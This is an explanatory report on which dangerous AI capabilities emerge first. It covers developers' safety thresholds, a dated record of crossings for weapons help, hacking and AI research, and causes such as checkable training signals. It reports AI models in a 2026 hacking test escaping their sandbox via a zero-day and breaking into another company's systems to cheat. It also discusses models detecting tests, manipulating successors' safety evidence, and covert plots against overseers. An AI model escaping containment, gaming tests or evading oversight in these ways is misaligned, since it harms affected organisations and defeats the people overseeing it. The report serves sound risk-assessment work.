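# Which dangerous AI capabilities emerge first, and which serve as early warnings

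## What is a dangerous capability, and when has one emerged?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data. Leading companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Training produces useful and harmful abilities together. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a program for its owner to repair can also find it for an intruder to exploit. Developers often learn what a new model can do only by testing it.

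A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause or enable severe harm, whether people misuse it or the system uses it on its own. Examples include hacking, helping with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, long-term planning, and AI research. A system that speeds up AI research also brings the other capabilities closer. These capabilities have not emerged at the same time, and their order matters for preparation because an early one may warn of a worse one or cause harm before defences are ready.

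### The 2023 list

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, gave the idea its usual form. The 21 authors, from AI companies, universities and research institutes, urged developers to test models for abilities that could contribute to harm on an extreme scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They listed nine, and did not claim that the list was complete:

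- Cyber-offense: finding flaws in computer systems, writing code that exploits them, and avoiding detection once inside.
- Deception: building believable falsehoods, predicting their effect on a person, and keeping track of what to withhold.
- Persuasion and manipulation: changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they would not otherwise do.
- Political strategy: the social modelling and planning needed to gain influence among many actors.
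- Weapons acquisition: gaining access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them when something goes wrong.
- AI development: building new AI systems, or making the people who build them much more productive.
- Situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and telling apart training, testing and real use.
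- Self-proliferation: escaping its environment, earning money, buying computing power and running copies of itself.

Shevlane and colleagues left broadly useful skills such as browsing the internet off their list, although those too could contribute to harm, so the boundary of the list is a matter of judgement. Carter Musheno uses a narrower definition in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). He says a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm".

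Applying that rule takes a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability would lead to a particular harm. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) describes one in which a model stands in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A malicious person without training asks for guidance, and the model answers questions and corrects mistakes at each stage, which lets many more people produce and release such a weapon. Setting out the steps shows which ones AI could help with and which it could not. For example, CSIS points out that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material.

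Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than with the other means available. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. But a trial of mid-2025 models, with 153 participants in a real laboratory, found no significant effect on whether participants completed a multi-stage task. The results are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying it out are separate steps in the threat model. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment in which two groups of determined amateurs, one with the model and one without, are told to make and release an actual weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so every measurement of uplift uses a harmless or partial substitute.

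### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished a model's ability to cause extreme harm from its propensity to do so. Propensity is how likely a system is to do something it is able to do.

A model's skill and its tendency to misuse that skill can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safety work on a model named Astra, describes giving two models the hardest tasks from a hacking test, with the surrounding security infrastructure left within reach as bait. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the bait in 56% of tests. Astra, a much better hacker, never did. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that surround its products, so the 56% is not a rate for ordinary use. But judging the models' danger by hacking skill alone would have missed this difference in behavior.

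A model that completes a hard task in a test has shown that it can do the task. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested, a possibility Shevlane and colleagues raised in 2023. Their working rule was therefore that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful aims.

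A model may do poorly on a test because the testers failed to get its best performance. Elicitation is the effort to get that performance, through tools, prompts, further training or computing power. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. Karnofsky warns that a model may also pass a test by repeating memorised solutions to similar problems. Testers therefore usually detect an ability some time after a model first had it, and occasionally they credit a model with an ability it lacks.

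### People using AI, and AI acting on its own

For Astra, OpenAI prepared for malicious users and for the model taking unauthorised actions when no malicious user is involved. The model could also take such actions inside the company before release.

The same ability can matter early for misuse and late for AI acting alone. A person with a laboratory and a motive may lack only expertise in weapons, so a model becomes dangerous in that person's hands once it can supply that expertise. An AI system with the same knowledge and no human partner would still have to get physical work done, which takes planning, money and probably the ability to deceive or hire people. Situational awareness, by contrast, matters earlier for AI acting alone. A criminal gains little from a model that can detect when it is being tested, but this ability would greatly help a system evading human oversight. Shevlane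 and colleagues add that the worst scenarios combine several capabilities, and that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes fill in a missing one.

The most extreme form of AI acting on its own is takeover, in which AI systems irreversibly gain control over human affairs against human wishes. This could conceivably begin inside an AI company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the possibility that AI systems used heavily within the company could manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. If a later generation of models then held positions of trust in government or the military, people might discover the problem too late to undo it.

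### Threshold, test, safeguard

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that names capability levels in advance and the safeguards each one requires. Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach in 2023, explains that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, from September 2023, to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. At least twelve developers have since published such policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts eight of them that set conditions for halting development. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the same idea.

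A developer uses threat models to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has said stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds in three fields: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, meaning that nobody could cause the harm with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places persuasion under other company rules, so a model could become extraordinarily persuasive without crossing any threshold in the framework.

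Most tests for dangerous capabilities are much easier than the real task, such as a set of questions about laboratory biology. A model that fails the biology questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but passing doesn't prove that a model is one. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by acting when a model nears the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it. Some set a lower alert threshold for this purpose.

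A developer's obligations when a model crosses a threshold depend on the level. At the level OpenAI calls High, where a model strengthens existing routes to severe harm, safeguards must be in place before release. At Critical, where a model opens unprecedented routes to such harm, they must also be in place during development. Meeting these obligations can take considerable time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in part of the company's training after a security incident and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level. It also estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

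The weak point is that the developer writes the threshold, runs the tests and, in most cases, decides whether the safeguards are enough. It can also rewrite the policy. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

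### Why the thresholds do not share a scale

Companies write their thresholds in unlike units, as these examples show.

| Developer and field | What counts as reaching the threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry (High) | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to a person |
| OpenAI, hacking (High) | Automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Work the model does itself |
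| OpenAI, AI self-improvement (High) | The equivalent of a very good mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Output of one company's staff |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replacing all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress through automation | Replacement of staff, or speed of progress |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | Heavy reliance on AI with access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge | Ability together with use |

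Help to a novice biologist and a doubled rate of progress can't be measured on a common scale. If hacking passes its threshold a year before biology does, hacking may have advanced faster, or the company may have set the hacking threshold lower. An unchanged model can even get closer to Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI because staff have given it more access and come to depend on it more.

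Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that capability thresholds in different fields may inadvertently be set at different levels of risk. They would prefer to start from a common measure, such as expected deaths or economic damage. American aviation regulators take this approach, holding that failures which prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can estimate the risks from AI nearly that confidently, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Comparisons within one company and one field are more reliable. For example, a model at OpenAI's Critical level for hacking is better at hacking than one that has only reached High.

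### Four dates for one ability

An ability can be called "first" because it was the first to show up in a test, to become reliable, to cross a developer's threshold, or to do harm, and hacking reached each of these points on a different date.

If a capability has emerged once AI systems have a handful of successes, however often they fail, then the ability to find previously unknown software flaws had emerged by 2025. According to CSIS, AI systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American military research agency DARPA, found 18 such flaws in real software and produced 11 repairs.

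Reliability came later, at different times for different tasks. By September 2026, Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. By then, a model could therefore attack known flaws dependably. A perfect score on ExploitBench does not show how dependably a model can break into a well-defended system from scratch.

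OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. The date of the crossing is more than three weeks earlier if a precautionary judgement counts.

AI caused harm before reaching the Critical level. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test used a zero-day to escape their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat. Astra was not involved. The damage was real but far below the scale for which OpenAI designed its thresholds, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The models also acted without a malicious user.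 It is harder to say when people's misuse of AI began to cause harm. Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that AI might already be making cybercriminals more productive, two years before any model passed the Critical threshold.

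## In what order have AI companies' danger thresholds been crossed?

AI companies reported reaching their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons first, in 2025. Thresholds for hacking followed in 2026, and in November of that year Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The table lists these announcements along with two alerts from Google DeepMind. The last column shows the number of months since the same developer's previous entry.

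| Date | Field | Developer | Model | Level | Basis | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Not ruled out | – |
| July 2025 | Biology and chemistry | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | High | Not ruled out | – |
| November 2025 | Hacking | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold | Alert only, critical level not reached | – |
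| February 2026 | Hacking | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | Not ruled out | 7 |
| February 2026 | Hacking | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert threshold | Alert only, critical level not reached | 3 |
| August 2026 | Hacking | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Not ruled out | 6 |
| September 2026 | Hacking | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Shown | Under 1 |
| November 2026 | AI research | Anthropic | No single model | Doubled pace of AI progress | Expected of future models | 18 |

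"Shown" means the developer concluded from its tests that a model has the ability. "Not ruled out" means the developer could no longer be confident from its tests that the model lacked the ability, so it acted as if the model had it. "Expected" means the developer forecast the ability from its rate of progress.

Only Astra's September rating is based on a demonstration. If a capability counts as having emerged only once a developer has demonstrated it, hacking came first and biology has not crossed the threshold. This is partly because hacking is easier to prove. Testers can run an attack on real software and see whether it works, but they can't let an amateur build a real biological weapon.

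### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include filters on weapons questions and tighter security. Anthropic describes this as a precaution, taken because the model had done well enough in tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with basic science training develop such weapons. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and attempts to get dangerous DNA past suppliers' screening.

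OpenAI reached the same point about two months later. It says its models were approaching High in biology in June 2025. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High, although it said then that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The two thresholds are fairly similar. OpenAI's threshold covers a novice creating a known threat. Anthropic's current version, from July 2026, covers people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and requires that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. So it is reasonable to conclude that by mid-2025 the leading models had become too capable for the available tests to give reassurance. Neither company claimed to know whether an amateur could have produced a weapon with one of these models.

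Both companies also have a higher threshold in this field. Anthropic's is reached when a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Its example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. With only the AI models of 2023, this team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. OpenAI's Critical level is reached when a model can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or when a model connected to laboratory equipment can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

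### Hacking

In February 2026 OpenAI "treated" GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that specialises in programming, as High in hacking. The rating was again a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model could automate an attack from beginning to end. By August the company used firmer language, describing later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol as "assessed" at High.

A model reaches Critical in hacking if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

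Part of the evidence that Astra had reached this level came from experts who tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI describes only a few targets, but its definition requires many, so even the rating marked "shown" involves some extrapolation.

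OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at Critical in hacking. OpenAI placed it below Critical in biology, and below the results it treats as indicative of High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in hacking in about seven months, but had not made the same step in biology after more than thirteen months. Hacking ability may have advanced faster, or the gap between High and Critical may be larger in biology.

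Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names critical capability levels, each the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Each level has a lower alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment.

Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking by November 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking, but Google again found that it had passed the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to the model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents. These results are too old to show how close Google's current models are to the critical level. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a model in late October 2026 that Google describes as state-of-the-art in cybersecurity.

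Google also measures hacking differently from OpenAI. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* uses expert input to estimate the cost of each step in several damaging past attacks, then estimates how much AI could reduce those costs. A model that writes excellent attack code might therefore still fall short of Google's critical level if writing the code was never the expensive part. The same model could be Critical under OpenAI's definition, which is based on what a model can do without a person guiding it. Google's alerts in 2025 and 2026 are thus weak evidence that its models were behind OpenAI's.

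### AI research

Anthropic would reach its threshold for automated research if models could replace its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if automation doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress, at the previous rate, in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain in one year. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this.

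Three further conditions apply:

- The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and not just more staff or computing power.
- The trend must look likely to produce still faster progress if it continues.

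Anthropic counts a doubling that it either observes or expects, and its announcement of 10 November 2026 relied on an expected one. The company based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this announcement, made in a filing to securities regulators, with Anthropic's other statements. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and concluded with some uncertainty that it did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

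Anthropic had come close to the threshold months before. In August 2026 it reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the confidential version of that report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold already, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed it. The date of the crossing is therefore uncertain by almost four months.

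There is good reason to act on a forecast, because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic admitted in a filing of 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. Zinner notes that the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster.

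Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's own AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's prediction, because Google was describing the present. Google may also use its own rate of progress as evidence in this field. It reasons that no outside group is likely to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than Google does, whereas attackers may work harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model.

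### Revised thresholds

The companies changed several thresholds while their models were approaching them. The main revisions were:

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Adds a threshold for AI research. A model able to copy itself and adapt on its own now prompts further testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Splits AI research into two levels: automating entry-level work, and dramatically speeding up progress. Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes. |
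| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion. |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation. |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrites the whole policy. |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Clarifies that a doubled pace refers to AI capabilities, not to the productivity of researchers. |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds "tracked" levels, for significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. |
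| May 2026 | Anthropic | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrows the threshold for AI research. |

Anthropic would probably have recorded an AI research crossing earlier if it had not rewritten its policy in February 2026. On 10 February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level research threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The new policy, which had no entry-level threshold, came into force two weeks later. If Anthropic had kept that threshold, a later model might well have crossed it before November. Anthropic now says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

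Anthropic's July revision excluded from the threshold cases in which AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it by a similar amount, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might simply continue without accelerating. It said it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing speed, but had found this hard to define. The narrower wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the date for which METR thought a crossing plausible.

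Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 had a separate set of critical levels for AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes. The April 2026 version instead has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, and keeps critical levels only for AI research and misuse. Google can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the critical level is still distant, so a second alert in the same field may mark a higher level of ability than the first.

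Changes like these can be reasonable, since a company learns more about a danger as its models approach it. Anthropic publishes a log of every revision, so readers can judge its reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. With thresholds this vague, two companies could test the same model and honestly disagree about whether it had crossed one.

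### Capabilities without a threshold

The record of crossed thresholds depends on which capabilities companies choose to track, as persuasion shows. OpenAI included persuasion as one of four fields in its first framework, in December 2023, but removed it in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical level for models whose powerful manipulative abilities could be misused to cause large-scale harm. It still tested for this when it assessed Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. A highly manipulative model could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

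Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for biological and chemical weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None covers hacking, so Anthropic's entries in the table go straight from weapons to AI research. This gap is not evidence that its models were poor hackers. Long-term planning is also missing from the table, because OpenAI's 2025 framework lists long-range autonomy as a research subject, and those subjects have no High or Critical level.

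A danger that nobody has thought of would not appear in the record of crossed thresholds either. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

The dates depend on when companies test. Google requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new model, so a model used only internally could pass a critical level some time before Google records it. OpenAI rated Astra during development, about four weeks before release. Comparing the two companies' dates could therefore make OpenAI's models look further ahead than they were.

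## Why do some dangerous capabilities arrive before others?

Part of the order comes from what companies choose to track, where they set thresholds and when they test. The rest comes from current training methods, which produce some capabilities more easily than others. Six causes matter most, and nearly all of them favour work that a model can do on a computer.

### Six causes

Developers first train language models on vast amounts of text, so the models learn much of what experts have written down, including facts about viruses and toxins, even if nobody set out to teach them. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026), in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, compared models with people on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The best model scored 81% in chemistry, where experts scored 43%, and 88% in biology, where experts scored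 61%. The lab cautions that such scores show breadth of recall more than ability to do science. Practical laboratory skills are harder to learn from text, because people often pass them on by demonstration.

Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a good score. Attempts are easiest to score when software can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or an attack breaks into a program. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario meant as a forecast, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) expected that training a model to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker. Persuasion is harder to score because someone has to measure its effect on people, and nobody can legally check whether a biological weapon works.

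Commercial demand affects which exercises developers pay for. Programming sells well, and hacking draws on many of the same skills. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that Anthropic often lists this test first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. AI companies also want models for their own use, since a model that speeds up AI research helps its developer build the next one.

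Feedback must also be fast and cheap. A drug trial gives a clear result, but it takes years and costs a lot, so a model can't learn from thousands of them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI research falls in between, because small experiments finish quickly but some important research decisions take months and a lot of computing power to evaluate.

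Some tasks require physical work or a laboratory. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) pictures near-future AI as a remote worker that can converse, plan, write code and use the internet, but can't do work that relies on physical presence or personal relationships. For hacking, he therefore considered finding and exploiting software flaws, but not spying in person. The need for physical work matters much less when a model only advises someone who already has a laboratory.

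The last cause is how much failure a task allows. An attacker searching for a way into a computer system may need only one success in many tries. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An AI system secretly plotting against its overseers has to avoid exposure at every step. If its plan has 300 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it finishes unnoticed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An unreliable model can therefore be dangerous at hacking long before it could carry out such a plan undetected.

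Real attempts are not fully independent, since a failed attack can alert the defenders. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies believe they can steal an American company's model "perhaps only once", because the company would then tighten its security. How much failure an attacker can tolerate therefore varies from one hack to another, as well as between hacking and plotting.

The table applies the six causes to five capabilities. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

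| Capability | Knowledge in text | Checkable answers | Commercial demand | Fast, cheap feedback | No hands needed | Tolerance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help | High for published science, low for practical skills | Low: a full test would need a real weapon | Indirect, through medicine and biology | Low: laboratory work is slow | Yes for advice, no for production | Low: failures waste materials and may injure or expose people |
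| Hacking | High | High: an attack works or fails | High, through programming and security | High | Yes | High when searching for flaws, low inside a closely watched network |
| Persuasion | High | Medium: someone must measure people's reactions | High, through sales and advertising | Medium | Yes | High for mass messages, low with one wary person |
| Long-term planning | Low: few complete records of long projects | Medium: some projects have a checkable result | High | Low: results can take months | Depends on the plan | Low for secret plans, higher for ordinary projects |
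| AI research | High for published methods | Medium: a computer can score an experiment but not the choice of question | Very high | Medium: large training runs are slow and costly | Yes, given enough computing power | High: a failed experiment costs only time and computing power |

Hacking has almost every advantage that helps a capability arrive early. Weapons help has few advantages besides the knowledge in training text, but that knowledge matters a lot when the threshold concerns advice to a novice. Long-term planning has little in its favor except strong demand. In *AI 2027*, the leading company spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks, which is a plausible response to the shortage of such records.

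AI research has nearly as many advantages as hacking, yet Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold nine months after OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking. This is probably because Anthropic's threshold, doubling the pace of AI progress, is much harder to meet than OpenAI's, automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

### One general ability

If a high threshold can explain why AI research capability arrives late, threshold heights might explain the rest of the order too. On this view, models have one general ability that improves all their capabilities at once, and the order in which they cross the thresholds mostly reflects how high companies set each one.

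Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a developer can only raise one underlying ability, which makes the model better at every task. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which improve together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

Even if models improved equally fast in every field, they could reach some thresholds before others because companies set them at different levels. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test scores into a single number for each model, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by some of the people behind *AI 2027*, puts its current growth at 15 points a year. If a company set its hacking threshold 15 points above its biology threshold, its models would reach the hacking threshold a year later. OpenAI first treated models as High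 in biology and in hacking seven months apart. At the same rate of growth, a difference of about nine points between the thresholds would explain that gap.

The statistical evidence for a general ability is strong. Researchers usually look for it with factor analysis, which finds a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied this method to 96 versions of recent models, all scored on the same twelve tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the tests' shared variation. Under a standard rule for deciding how many factors to keep, only one qualified.

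Some of this agreement may reflect the passage of time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores can rise together even if developers improve each ability separately. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date cut that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was so small that the true change could be zero.

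Zhu also tested how well a model's other scores predicted its results on tests of professional work and tool use. A single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small advantage disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods.

Earlier studies give a similar picture:

- Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. Of the six structures they compared, a general factor plus a separate factor for each test gave the most accurate predictions. They also found that progress on one test as models grew larger could go with worse performance on another.
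- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten tests.
- Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied how far the general factor reflects model size. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns removed the effect of size.
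- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that a single number predicted models' test scores well, but that some models still did better in one field and worse in another than their number implied.
- Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. If abilities were largely separate, the second figure should be much lower.

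The six causes are still useful alongside these results. A high correlation means that models which do well on one test usually do well on another, but two perfectly correlated abilities could still cross their danger thresholds years apart if one requires a much higher level of general ability. The six causes help explain why breaking into a browser might require less general ability than secretly carrying out a year-long plan.

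The studies also provide little evidence about some dangerous capabilities. Zhu's twelve tests cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents, following instructions and professional work, but not persuasion. A model's persuasive ability might follow the general factor closely or hardly at all.

### Uneven profiles

Companies set their thresholds at different levels, a problem that comparing models with people avoids. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab made this comparison by estimating separate scores for four skills. By the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every group of people, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge. Models had been ahead in this skill since 2023. In agentic work, where a model works through a long task instead of answering a question, the best models were only just reaching the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract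 puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts. The four separate scores also predicted test results much better than a single index did.

The gap of about three years between scientific knowledge and agentic work fits the pattern of weapons knowledge arriving early and long-term planning arriving more slowly, and companies' thresholds can't explain it. Its exact size is uncertain because the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test, and few measurements of people doing agentic work. People also specialise, so a model that has learned a whole field's literature has an easy advantage on tests of recall.

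Epoch AI found a smaller sign of unevenness among models. The general factor captured about half the variation in its data, and the next pattern was being good at operating computers but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named this pattern "Claudiness" because the five models that fitted it best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately, though the pattern was only borderline significant. If that is right, a company could delay a dangerous ability by not training for it. This would be difficult with hacking, because much of the relevant training also makes a model better at ordinary programming.

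### Predictions made in advance

Once dangerous capabilities have emerged, it is easy to find reasons for their order. Predicting the order is a harder test, and past predictions have had mixed success.

In its first safety framework, from September 2023, Anthropic expected AI to raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe first through non-state attackers. This prediction has held up well for weapons, since companies have announced that models crossed thresholds only for helping people with little training, not for helping experts. But Anthropic chose to test for biological weapons first, which made it more likely to find this danger first. The prediction is harder to judge for hacking, because OpenAI's thresholds do not distinguish criminals from governments.

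Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media in October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. This prediction can't be tested against the record of capability thresholds, because OpenAI no longer rates persuasion, Google DeepMind has announced no crossing for harmful manipulation, and Altman was comparing persuasion with general intelligence, not with hacking or weapons.

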